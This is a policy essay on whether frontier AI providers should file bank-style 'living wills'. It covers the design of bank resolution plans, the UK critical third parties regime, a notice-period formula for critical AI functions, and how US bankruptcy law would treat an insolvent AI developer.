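# Living wills for AI providers: planning the wind-down and continuity of critical AI services on the model of bank resolution

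## Bank living wills and how an AI service is supplied

A living will, formally a resolution plan, is a document in which a large financial company explains how it could fail without stopping the services that others depend on. Regulators use "resolution" to mean a managed failure in which essential services continue while owners and creditors bear the losses. The largest US banks have filed these plans since 2012.

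Frontier AI providers, the companies that develop and serve the most capable AI models, have no comparable duty in the United States, although hospitals, banks and software firms now build on their models. Whether governments could sensibly impose one depends on what a bank's plan contains and how an AI service reaches its users.

### Why a bank's failure harms outsiders

Most companies can fail without much harm to outsiders. When a furniture maker closes, its creditors lose money, but its customers can buy chairs elsewhere. Banks are different because of how they fund themselves. Sykes (2018), in *Regulatory Reform 10 Years After the Financial Crisis*, traces their fragility to two features of that funding. Banks borrow heavily, so shareholders' money covers only a small fraction of their assets. They also borrow for short periods and lend for long ones. A depositor can withdraw tomorrow,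 while the mortgage that the deposit funded runs for decades. Creditors as a group would do best to leave their money in the bank, but each one who begins to doubt the bank has good reason to withdraw before the others. The bank must then sell loans and securities quickly at low prices, which can turn doubts about its solvency into actual insolvency.

The damage spreads because financial firms hold claims on each other. Small banks keep deposits at large ones, and large banks, securities firms and insurers trade derivatives among themselves. A failing bank's forced sales also push down the price of similar assets at firms that had no dealings with it, and businesses then find it harder to borrow. In March 2008 Bear Stearns, then the fifth-largest American investment bank, told the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) that it could no longer refinance its short-term debt. Over that year the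 government rescued Bear Stearns, the insurer AIG and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac but let Lehman Brothers fail, as the Congressional Research Service's *“Too Big to Fail” Financial Institutions* (2024) recounts. A rescue puts taxpayers' money at risk and arguably encourages other firms to gamble, but a collapse hurts people who had no part in the failed firm's risk-taking.

Congress tried to avoid that choice with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 165(d), now in the U.S. Code under *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, requires bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $250 billion in assets to file plans for their own "rapid and orderly resolution". The plans go to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. According to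 the Federal Reserve, the largest and most complex groups file every two years and other large ones every three, some of them in shortened form. The ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (May 2026) reports that the latest review covered the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones.

The same section covers any nonbank financial company that a council of regulators places under Federal Reserve supervision. The council designated four companies (AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife), and all four designations had ended by 2018. The Federal Reserve never completed its tougher standards for such firms. Critics had objected that rules written for banks did not fit other businesses, according to the Congressional Research Service. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, confirmed in a January 2026 speech that no companies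 were designated (Gould, 2026, *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*). Anyone who proposes living wills for AI companies faces the same objection, which critics raised even when the rules were being extended only to other financial companies.

### What a plan contains

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Resolution Plans* (2019), the joint rule of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, lists in detail what a living will must contain. A bank starts by identifying its critical operations, those whose failure or discontinuance would threaten US financial stability. To do this, it must list the markets in which it takes part, judge how much each one matters to the financial system, and then judge how much each market depends on the bank. The regulators can add operations that the bank left out. "Critical function" is a broader term, suited to hospitals and software as well as finance, for a service whose sudden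 stop would seriously harm people or organisations outside the firm.

Next the bank identifies the legal entities and shared services that each critical operation depends on. A large bank is made up of many companies, so one subsidiary may run a payments desk while a second holds the software licence and a third employs the engineers. If the third goes bankrupt, payments can stop even though the first is financially sound. The rule therefore requires the bank to map its operations to its subsidiaries and to inventory its important computer systems, listing each system's legal owner or licensor and its service agreements. The bank must also identify shared staff and facilities whose loss would disrupt its operations.

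The plan's strategy then sets out which parts the group would sell, recapitalise or liquidate, in what order, and how long each step would take. The bank has to explain how it tests whether a proposed sale is feasible. A public summary describes the range of possible buyers, among other things, but much of the rest stays confidential.

In a separate analysis, the bank estimates the funding and capital that each important subsidiary needs, in ordinary times and in distress, and where it would find them. It must allow for failing during a severe recession, and it may not count on extraordinary government support. Gould, who used to validate such estimates for banks, calls the models behind them "highly assumptions-driven" and complains that they still constrain banks' behaviour.

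Last, the bank lists the weaknesses that could defeat its own plan and gives a timetable for repairing them. Most of a living will's benefit arguably comes from these repairs, which help even if the plan is never used. Gould objects that, in making such changes, banks have rearranged their legal structures to satisfy the planners and now serve customers somewhat less efficiently.

The regulators can enforce these rules. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly find a plan "not credible", the bank normally has 90 days to submit a better one. If it does not, they can impose stricter capital or liquidity requirements or restrict its growth. After two more years without an adequate plan, they can order it to sell parts of its business. However, a bankruptcy court or a receiver (the person or body in charge of a failed firm) does not have to follow the plan. Living wills went unused in the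 panic of March 2023 (Zhang, 2026).

The requirement is also changing. The FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, wants less narrative in the plans and faster access to a failing bank's operational data (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*). Later in June, the agency proposed cutting big banks' planning requirements (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*).

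Under Dodd-Frank, the parent company plans for ordinary bankruptcy. Its managers have a recognised role in that process, so it makes sense for them to write the plan. The parent's insured bank goes to the FDIC instead, which has a separate planning rule for large banks. Congress also gave the FDIC a reserve power, the Orderly Liquidation Authority, to take over a failing financial group outside bankruptcy. As of September 2024, the FDIC had never used it. AI companies have no standing receiver like the FDIC, though there are proposals for one.

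### Recovery, resolution and continuity

Recovery means saving the firm. A weakening bank stops paying dividends, raises new capital and perhaps sells a division, and its shareholders still own it at the end. A neighbouring section of Dodd-Frank, reproduced by PolicyRisk, requires the Federal Reserve to write rules for this stage. Their demands grow as the firm weakens, from limits on payouts and acquisitions to changes of management and sales of assets. Resolution starts once recovery has failed or has no prospect of working. It aims to protect the firm's essential services, and the owners may lose everything.

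Business continuity, unlike resolution, deals with interruptions of minutes or days at a company that still has staff, money and permission to operate. If a data centre floods or a software update goes wrong, the company switches to a backup site. An AI provider can be very good at continuity and still have no resolution plan, and a backup data centre will not keep its service running if the company cannot pay to run it.

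### One request, from the hospital to the chip

Suppose a hospital uses software that drafts discharge summaries. When a doctor requests a summary, the hospital's record system sends the patient's notes to the drafting application. The hospital controls the notes, but a software vendor typically owns the application, including the instructions it adds to the notes and the checks it runs on the resulting draft. The path is much the same in a bank, except that the bank may have written the application itself.

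The application then calls the model over the internet, either directly from the AI developer or through a cloud company that offers the developer's model alongside its own products. The choice makes little technical difference but could matter a lot legally, because it determines whom the vendor has a contract with and who may cut off its account. The receiving system checks the account, records the usage for billing, and passes the request to a data centre with spare capacity. The cloud host owns or leases the building, the network and usually the machines.

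Inside the data centre, specialised chips hold a copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Serving software converts the notes into small units of text called tokens, and the chips use the weights to calculate a reply one token at a time. The reply returns along the same path, usually within seconds. The developer normally owns the weights and much of the serving software, but the chips may belong to the cloud host, a leasing company or another AI firm that rents out machines.

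Claude, the model family of the US developer Anthropic, depends on infrastructure owned by several companies. It runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, with further capacity linked to Broadcom and SpaceX, according to the technology site AlgeriaTech. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a reported deal for up to a million of Google's own chips and another, worth close to $100 billion, for Amazon's Trainium chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written for investors while the company's stock-market filing was still secret, adds a reported $1.25 billion a month for computing from xAI and a chip lease of about $36 billion that would stay off the balance sheet. These accounts are all second-hand. For a wind-down, the totals matter less than the contract terms, especially whether a supplier may end the contract when its customer becomes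 insolvent.

AlgeriaTech counts Claude's availability on several clouds as resilience for its buyers. That spread helps in an outage, but in an insolvency every copy would still depend on Anthropic paying its bills. The cloud hosts would also have mixed interests. Amazon sells computing to Anthropic and owns shares in it, and capefearadvisors quotes Amazon attributing most of a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter to that stake. If Anthropic failed, Amazon could be an unpaid supplier and lose money as a shareholder while controlling machines that the service needs.

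This part of the bank rule fits AI providers badly. It defines a "material entity" as a subsidiary or foreign office of the bank, so its central map covers one corporate group. Banks must also list licences, service agreements and major counterparties, but only as additions to the map. For an AI provider that relies on other companies' data centres, they would be most of the map. To keep the service running, a receiver who controlled the model's weights would also need access to chips, and a cloud host with chips would need the right to use the weights.

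### Four ways a service can stop

*Insolvency* means that the provider cannot pay its debts. An AI provider may owe suppliers for years while its customers can leave at short notice, the reverse of a bank, which owes money at short notice and holds assets that pay off slowly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points to this mismatch between Anthropic's cloud commitments and its customers' freedom to leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic does not look about to fail on these figures, but they show how much it depends on continued demand. Some politicians already oppose a rescue. Luckey (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, reports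 that in October 2026 Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a nonbinding resolution under which failing AI companies would go into bankruptcy without a bailout.

*Government order.* A public authority might order a provider to switch a model off, even if the provider is financially healthy. A bill that US lawmakers introduced in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security issue such orders for systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In November, a report prepared with expert advice for California's governor recommended a similar emergency power for the state.

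*Withdrawal because the model is unsafe.* The developer finds a dangerous fault and takes the model down. Under California's recommendations, companies would prepare for this with independently checked procedures for shutting down their models. Continuity is the wrong goal for an unsafe model, since keeping it running would prolong the danger. The hospital still needs its discharge summaries, so it needs an older model, a competitor's model or more staff.

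A solvent provider may choose to retire a model or leave a line of business because its chips would earn more elsewhere. It has the money, staff and time to give users notice. But unless their contracts provide for it, users cannot make the firm keep the service running until they have moved.

| How the service stops | Who decides | Can the firm still pay? | Should the model run during the transition? |
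|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | The board, creditors or a court | No | Usually |
| Government order | A public authority | Often, at first | Only if the order allows it |
| Withdrawal as unsafe | The developer | Often, at first | No |
| Voluntary closure | The developer or its owners | Yes | Yes, until users have moved |

Congress designed bank living wills for insolvency. The joint rule lists three signs of "material financial distress": losses that will use up the company's capital, debts greater than its assets, and inability to pay what it owes in the normal course of business. A profitable AI developer ordered to switch off its best model would show none of these signs at first. It might show all of them some months later, because it would lose the model's revenue but still be bound by its computing contracts. An AI living will would therefore have to cover a shutdown, an insolvency,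 and a shutdown that leads to insolvency.

### Whether any law requires an AI living will

No US law in force in early December 2026 requires an AI developer to file a living will. Dodd-Frank does not cover these companies because its nonbank provisions apply to financial firms. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three state laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and Illinois, deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California has since added two laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems and the other creating a state register of AI auditors, but neither deals with the orderly failure of a provider.

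The answer is less certain outside the United States. The 2024 text of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models, but it has no provision for winding up a developer.

The pending American proposals focus on stopping models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the November recommendations, which pair the emergency shutdown power with state-set safety standards and independent testing. A day later, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with a comparable federal power. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, points out that none of this is law yet and that nobody has specified what evidence would justify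 an order. It also raises the question of what would happen to the operations of businesses that rely on someone else's model if an authority shut it down. The California announcement contains no proposal for keeping those businesses supplied.

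## Which AI services would need a plan

An authority that wanted to require living wills for AI would first have to decide which services need one. Most would not. If a chatbot that suggests recipes closes, its users can switch to another the same evening, but a bank that lost its fraud screening might have to stop approving card payments. US law selects banks for living wills mainly by size. Size is a poor guide for AI, because the same model can serve both the recipe chatbot and the bank. Researchers began looking for a better criterion in 2020, when they were considering social media, and the UK has since put one into law for companies that supply the financial sector.

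### From important banks to important technology

Öhman and Aggarwal (2020), in *What if Facebook goes down?*, asked what would happen to the people who rely on Facebook if it closed. They proposed a new category, "systemically important technological institutions", modelled on the financial institutions whose failure would damage the wider economy. A company belongs in the category if communities use its service as critical infrastructure and its disorderly closure would harm them. In Laos, for example, Facebook was the main messaging service and social network, and in effect the web, because Google had not yet properly indexed the Lao language. Öhman and Aggarwal set no threshold for how many people must depend on a service, or how heavily.

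They also noticed that a service can close while people still need it. Friendster, a social network, was growing fast in South East Asia while it lost its users in North America. Many of the communities that depend most on Facebook live where it earns least, so its main platform could become unprofitable while remaining vital to them. Similarly, a developer might retire an older AI model that earns little, even if it is the only model a hospital has tested on its patients' notes.

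Öhman and Aggarwal suggested giving a regulator resolution powers over these companies. The regulator could order a failing company to continue its essential services or help move them to another provider, and faster insolvency proceedings would support this. The companies would also have to plan for their own failure. The proposal is only a sketch, and Öhman and Aggarwal accept that the analogy with banks and public utilities has "evident limitations".

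A later article in the Texas Law Review, *Systemically Important Technology*, quotes them and works out a designation procedure. It starts from the factors used by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the group of US regulators that once designated AIG and MetLife. The council uses size, substitutability and interconnectedness to estimate how much damage a firm's distress would do to others, and leverage, liquidity risk and maturity mismatch to estimate how vulnerable the firm is to distress. The article carries over the first three. Regulators could measure size by revenue, interconnectedness by mapping which firms supply which, and substitutability by asking how quickly and easily a firm's clients could switch to a competitor.

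A Technology Stability Oversight Council would apply these criteria. Its members would be the heads of the federal agencies for communications, consumer protection, cybersecurity and internet policy, together with the Federal Reserve. The council could first set a simple numerical threshold, such as a number of users, then request information from the firms above it, and finally invite them to argue their case. Designated firms would have to run regular stress tests, write living wills and perhaps keep a fund for emergency repairs.

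The article's provisional list of candidates includes the big cloud companies, Zoom and the domain registrar GoDaddy, which a RAND study had found to be one of the most interconnected firms in the US economy. Facebook is not on it, because losing updates from friends "is not the same as losing access to your money". The two proposals disagree about Facebook, the company that prompted the first one, because Öhman and Aggarwal count social and political harm to communities, while *Systemically Important Technology* focuses mainly on economic damage. An authority choosing AI services would also have to decide which kinds of harm count. A companion chatbot that many isolated people talk to every day might qualify under the first approach but probably not under the second.

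The Texas article also concedes that panics, in which sound firms fail after weak ones, are unique to finance. This weakens the case for copying bank rules wholesale, but it matters less for choosing which services need a plan, because a hospital that loses its note-writing software is worse off even if no other AI company fails.

### The UK's critical third parties

The UK regime is the closest working example. Section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Treasury designate a supplier to financial firms as a "critical third party", but only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much the services matter to activities that are essential to the economy or to financial stability, and how many and what types of financial firms use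 them. It must also consult the regulators and give the supplier a chance to object.

The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The Treasury's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, lists the British or European arms of four cloud companies: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) names the legal entities. Oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system, and the government expects the list to stay short.

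The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2024) sets out the duties. Within three months of designation, a supplier must give the regulators an interim assessment of how well it complies. For the cloud companies, that deadline fell in mid-October. Within a year of designation, a supplier must document the people, technology and outside companies behind each systemic service, write a playbook for serious incidents and rehearse it with a sample of its customers. It must also set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each service and regularly test whether it could stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" circumstances. It must report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms.

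Rule 4.11 of the same rulebook comes closest to a living will. A supplier must have measures ready for the termination of a systemic service "for any reason". These must include arrangements to end the service in an orderly and timely way and, where applicable, to transfer it to the customer or someone else. The supplier must also be able to return its customers' data and other assets. Guidance from the Bank of England (2024) and the two other regulators lists insolvency, sanctions, court rulings and incidents beyond recovery among the possible causes. A similar rule for AI would apply whatever caused a service to end. Under the guidance, suppliers should prepare during normal business and share their termination plans so that customers can write their own exit plans.

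But the rule provides no money. According to the Bank of England guidance, the regime sets no detailed capital or liquidity requirements, although a supplier should be able to show that it is financially viable. A court-appointed insolvency practitioner may apply to have the termination rule waived or modified. Under the guidance, suppliers are also not expected to hand over their intellectual property "beyond what is necessary to enable an orderly termination and transition". That wording could matter a great deal for AI, because if hospitals or banks needed three months to stop using a model, someone would have to run its weights during that time, and a temporary licence to do so might count as necessary. The regulators have not had to decide this, because none of the nine designated companies is a stand-alone AI developer.

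Google is a partial exception because it sells its own Gemini models through its cloud business. The regulators oversee Gemini only if it counts as a systemic service, and the July announcement does not list which services are systemic.

The European Union has a longer list under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). In November 2025 its financial supervisors designated 19 technology providers, including the cloud arms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, telecoms operators, data-centre companies and consultancies, but again no stand-alone AI developer. Unlike the British Act, DORA explicitly lists the difficulty of replacing a provider as a criterion. A provider can fall under both regimes, and the UK regulators have signed a memorandum on coordinating this kind of oversight, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*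 (2026).

### Why no AI developer is on the UK list

The British powers had existed since January 2025, but the Treasury had not designated any supplier when Amazon's cloud failed that October. Financial Institutions News reported that faults at a data-centre hub in northern Virginia restricted access to Lloyds Banking Group's online services, the London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the UK tax authority's website. City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* traces the outage to a failure in automation systems. MPs on the Treasury Committee then pressed officials on why designation was so slow. The outage showed that one supplier's failure can affect many organisations at once. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a permanent closure, because Amazon had the money and staff to restore the service.

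In January 2026 the committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (JD Supra, *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*). The Treasury replied in April that it was still gathering evidence but expected to make its first decisions in 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability rejected the committee's view that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

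By July the Treasury had designated cloud providers as critical third parties, which was half of what the committee wanted. The committee welcomed the designations but added that the government might need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

The July announcement does not explain why AI developers were left out. Part of the reason may be procedural, since the Treasury generally acts on recommendations from the regulators, and the responsible minister, Rachel Blake, told the committee that she intended to designate only a small number of suppliers (letter quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026)). The legal test also concerns threats to the financial system as a whole,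 which are easier to show for a cloud service that runs banks' accounts than for a model that summarises their documents.

The cloud designations may already reach AI developers indirectly, because many customers use models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The Prudential Regulation Authority calls an outside company that is essential to a systemic service a "key nth-party provider", and the cloud company must manage the risks it poses. The guidance lists the insolvency of such a provider as a scenario to test. This could help, but only if access to the model counts as part of a systemic service, and it would not cover banks that buy directly from the developer. Amazon can prepare for Anthropic's insolvency, but it cannot make Anthropic keep a reserve or stop Anthropic's creditors from seizing assets.

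In October 2026 the government also tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Inspections might reveal that a provider is fragile, but somebody would still have to plan for its failure.

### How far finance and government depend on AI suppliers

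Outside suppliers now provide 53% of the AI systems that matter most to UK financial firms, up from 35% in 2024, according to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Across all AI systems, the share is 39%, up from 33%. Only about 7% of systems fall into the most important group, down from 16% two years earlier, although the number in that group has grown. Most AI in British finance is therefore not critical, which favours a narrow list of services that need a plan, but critical systems are quickly becoming more dependent on suppliers.

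Financial firms also know much less about the AI they buy than the AI they build. In the same survey, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI they had built, but only 24% did for AI they had bought. For the latter, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and on contracts. Those may be adequate while a supplier is solvent, but an insolvent supplier may be unable to honour either. Critical dependence on outside suppliers is a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents today, and 63% expect it to be one within three years.

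These figures cover more than frontier models. "Third-party AI" includes conventional fraud-scoring software that a bank could run on its own machines and that would keep working without OpenAI or Anthropic. In the previous round of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), large general-purpose models made up 17% of AI uses. The market for models was also less concentrated than the market for cloud computing. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, while the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers named, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE and FCA report on AI in financial services*. This difference may help explain why the Treasury began with the cloud, but the numbers are two years old and probably out of date.

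Treasury ministers and officials use HMT-GPT, an internal tool built on Claude and ChatGPT, according to a minister's written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Treasury* (2026). It is harder to establish that they depend on it, since they could presumably still write a briefing without it. A House of Commons committee has raised a more serious concern about models that the US government can restrict. Its July 2026 report cited US restrictions on Anthropic's latest models and later limits on access to OpenAI's, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. A British hospital or ministry could therefore lose access to a model because of a US government decision.

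The critical third parties regime provides no comparable evidence for hospitals or electricity networks, because section 312L covers only suppliers to financial firms. To collect such evidence from a hospital, an authority would have to ask which model each application uses, how staff would work without it and how long a replacement would take. Adoption figures alone would not be enough, because a hospital might use a drafting tool on every ward and still manage if its doctors went back to typing.

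### Starting with functions

Both the British and the European regimes designate companies. The UK then sensibly limits oversight to a company's systemic services, but an AI regime would do better to start with the function. An authority would choose a function such as card-fraud screening, ask banks which suppliers their screening depends on, and designate those whose loss would stop it at many banks at once. It might designate a small software vendor but not the famous AI developer whose model the vendor uses, if the vendor could replace that model within a day.

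This also keeps the plan to a manageable size. A large developer may serve students, advertisers, programmers and hospitals with the same weights on the same chips. If it failed, the plan would have to keep only enough computing capacity for the hospitals and any other functions the authority had chosen, and the rest of the business could close.

The legal duties must fall on companies, because companies write the plans, own the weights and pay the electricity bills. An insolvency also affects a whole company, whichever functions the authority has chosen to protect. The authority therefore needs to designate both functions and companies, using the list of functions to determine the list of companies.

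The main difficulty is that an AI developer often does not know what its customers use its model for. It may see the hospital's discharge summaries only as text from a software vendor's account. Hospitals and vendors would therefore have to report which AI services they depend on, as financial firms partly do in the survey. The British figures suggest that this need not mean questioning everyone. Almost half of the firms in the survey reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of the total, according to Wraight.

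Someone would also have to pay for the extra supervision. The UK regulators are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing the providers on their present list (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)). The list would need frequent revision. The UK made its first designations eighteen months after it gained the power to do so, and a new AI function can go from a trial to routine use in that time.

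### How much notice users need

Once an authority has identified a critical function, it can use two numbers to calculate how long the service would have to continue after users learn that it will end. The *switching time* is how long a user takes to move the function to another provider, or to people, and check that it works. The *tolerable outage* is the longest the function can be interrupted without serious harm.

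Suppose users start moving on the day they receive notice. If the service stops before they have finished, they go without it for the switching time minus the notice period. That gap must be no longer than the tolerable outage, so:

notice needed ≥ switching time − tolerable outage

If the result is zero or negative, users need no notice. Three hypothetical cases show how this works.

| Function | Switching time | Tolerable outage | Minimum notice |
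|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud screening | 30 days | 4 hours | 29 days 20 hours |
| Clinical notes | 90 days | 2 days | 88 days |
| Coding assistant | 2 days | 14 days | None |

After four hours without screening, the bank would have to let fraud through or refuse payments. It needs 30 days to connect a new model, test it on past transactions and adjust it so that it does not block too many honest customers. The hospital can manage for two days because its doctors can write their own notes, but then appointments start to back up. It needs three months to connect a replacement to its record system and check the drafts for errors. The programmers could work by hand for two weeks and need only two days to change tools.

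Fraud screening is the most urgent function in an outage, but clinical notes need almost three times as much notice. An authority that ranked services only by how quickly an interruption causes harm would put the bank first and might give the hospital far too little time. The switching time deserves most of the scrutiny because, when switching takes months, it hardly matters whether the tolerable outage is four hours or two days.

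The result also has to be compared with the notice that users can count on. In a voluntary closure, a contractual promise of 30 days' notice would be just enough for the bank but 58 days too short for the hospital. In an insolvency, the promise may be worthless unless somebody pays to keep the model running. If a developer withdraws a model because it is dangerous, there may be no notice at all, and the formula gives the length of the harmful gap, which is 88 days for the hospital. Because the model cannot stay on, the hospital could reduce the gap only by shortening its switching time in advance, perhaps by keeping a second model connected and tested. Cutting the switching time to ten days would reduce the harmful gap to eight.

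The estimates can easily be wrong. A hospital that has never changed models can't be sure how long it would take, and its managers may prefer an optimistic figure in an exit plan. Rehearsals would help. A more serious problem is that a time that is realistic for one hospital may be far too short when three hundred switch together, because they would compete for the same engineers and the remaining providers might not have enough chips. *Systemically Important Technology* raises a similar worry that if a cloud provider with about a third of the market stopped, the remaining companies could run short of capacity. Estimates of switching time should therefore assume that all customers leave at once.

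The British rules already supply part of what the test needs. The Prudential Regulation Authority requires a designated supplier to tell its customers the maximum disruption it has set for each systemic service. But the supplier chooses that limit, and its customers know how long they would need to switch. An authority would have to compare the limit with those switching times and check that customers could tolerate the disruption it allows.

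The authority has to decide whether a function is critical before it does the subtraction, because the test does not measure how bad the harm is. A museum might need 200 days to replace an AI tour guide, but no outsider would suffer much in the meantime.

### Whether designation would promise a rescue

Designation could backfire if lenders took it as a sign that the government would never let the company fail. They would then offer it lower interest rates than its rivals, so it could borrow more and take bigger risks. Cheaper borrowing would be a considerable advantage for an AI developer with enormous computing bills.

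In a letter to the Treasury Committee quoted in Beyond the Vote, Blake states that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services, and that financial firms keep their own responsibilities. This should discourage banks from treating the list as an endorsement. However, it does not address lenders, who care about whether the government would step in, not how good the service is.

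Investors expect a government to rescue a company when enough others depend on it, whether or not it is on an official list of critical providers. The US government rescued Bear Stearns and AIG in 2008, before the Financial Stability Oversight Council existed to designate firms. If most British banks screened payments with one company's model, its lenders could infer that ministers would be reluctant to let it fail. A workable wind-down plan gives ministers an alternative to a rescue.

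*Systemically Important Technology* recounts that when the US council proposed to designate MetLife, the insurer submitted more than 21,000 pages to try to prevent it, and lost by nine votes to one. That effort also suggests that MetLife did not see designation mainly as a valuable guarantee. But this is only one company, and American designation brought the prospect of tougher financial rules, which could have outweighed a real benefit. The British regime has no capital requirements to offset any such benefit.

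The objection is therefore strongest where designation comes without the means to manage a failure. Under rules like the UK's, a designated AI developer that ran out of cash would have a termination plan but no reserve to pay for it. Ministers would have publicly declared its service critical, and public money might be the quickest way to keep it running. Designating functions rather than companies would reduce the problem somewhat. The official notice could state that it protects card-fraud screening for 30 days, whoever provides the screening, and that it offers no protection to shareholders or lenders.

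## Who takes over when an AI provider becomes insolvent

A promise to protect card-fraud screening for 30 days means little unless someone has the power to keep it. Without a standing receiver like the FDIC, a bankrupt AI developer would go through ordinary bankruptcy court, under a law written mainly to pay creditors.

### The filing and the stay

The company's board normally decides when to file for bankruptcy, although creditors can also ask a court to open a case. Users have no say in the timing. The board will usually choose Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code if it hopes to reorganise or to sell a working business, and Chapter 7 if it expects only to sell the remaining assets.

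As soon as the company files, section 362 of the Code imposes an automatic stay, which bars lenders from seizing the company's property and suppliers from suing over old bills unless the court allows it. This helps users, because a single seizure could stop the model. The stay does not generally block authorities that are enforcing safety laws, so a bankrupt developer would still have to obey an order to switch off a model.

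Under Chapter 11, the existing managers normally keep running the company as "debtor in possession", though a judge can replace them with a trustee for reasons such as fraud or gross mismanagement. For an AI service, this has an advantage over bank resolution because the people who know how to serve the model stay in charge. Under Chapter 7, a trustee, typically a lawyer or accountant, takes over at once to sell the assets and divide the proceeds. The trustee may run the business for a limited period with the court's permission, but few would know how to keep a large model working across thousands of chips.

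### Which contracts survive

Section 365 lets a bankrupt company choose, for each unfinished contract, whether to *assume* it, which means paying any arrears and performing it in full, or *reject* it, which counts as a breach. The other party to a rejected contract can claim damages, but only as an ordinary unsecured creditor, who may receive a few cents on the dollar.

Many supply contracts let the supplier end the contract if its customer becomes insolvent. Section 365 makes most of those clauses unenforceable once a bankruptcy case begins, except in some contracts that the law bars a company from transferring, such as many intellectual property licences. A cloud host therefore could not normally drop an AI developer merely because it had filed for bankruptcy. But the host can insist on payment for what it supplies after the filing, so the stay gives time only to a company that still has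 cash or can borrow.

The right to reject contracts would be very useful to a developer with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's. The developer could cancel the capacity it no longer needed and keep enough to serve its hospital and bank customers. However, it must keep or reject each contract as a whole. If one agreement covers all the capacity, the developer cannot keep just a tenth of it without the host's consent. A living will could avoid this problem by requiring a separate computing contract for critical functions.

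The same rule applies to users' contracts. The software vendor that supplies the hospital's discharge summaries has a contract with the developer, and the developer can reject it. In a Chapter 7 case, the law treats most such contracts as rejected unless the trustee adopts them within 60 days, but the hospital in the earlier example needs 88 days' notice. Section 365(n) lets companies that license intellectual property from a bankrupt owner go on using it. This does little for a vendor that only sends requests over the internet, because it has no copy of the model.

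### How the assets are sold

Most of the value in a failed AI company would probably pass to new owners under section 363, which lets a bankrupt company sell assets outside the ordinary course of business with court approval. The buyer can take the assets free of most earlier claims, so companies facing many lawsuits often sell this way. The seller usually signs a contract with a "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets the minimum price, and then holds an auction.

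Congress added a safeguard for personal data to the Bankruptcy Code. If the company's privacy policy forbids passing on customers' information, the company may sell that information only in line with the policy or with a judge's approval. Before deciding whether to approve the sale, the judge hears from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises on its effects. The Code has no equivalent ombudsman for people who need the service to continue.

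### Where users and creditors want different things

Managers of a company in Chapter 11 have a duty to preserve its value for creditors. This often suits users too, because a working service with customers sells for more than its chips alone.

Suppose that serving hospitals costs a bankrupt developer $5 million a week and brings in $2 million. Running the service for the 13 weeks the hospitals need to switch would cost creditors $39 million. If a buyer would pay $50 million more for a running service than for a closed one, creditors gain $11 million by keeping it open. If the buyer would pay only $10 million more, they lose $29 million, and the managers should close the service. This calculation leaves out the harm to patients unless somebody pays the managers to take account of it.

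Creditors and customers can also disagree about a service that stays open. A buyer will generally offer more for customer data that it can use freely, which benefits creditors but leaves customers with less privacy.
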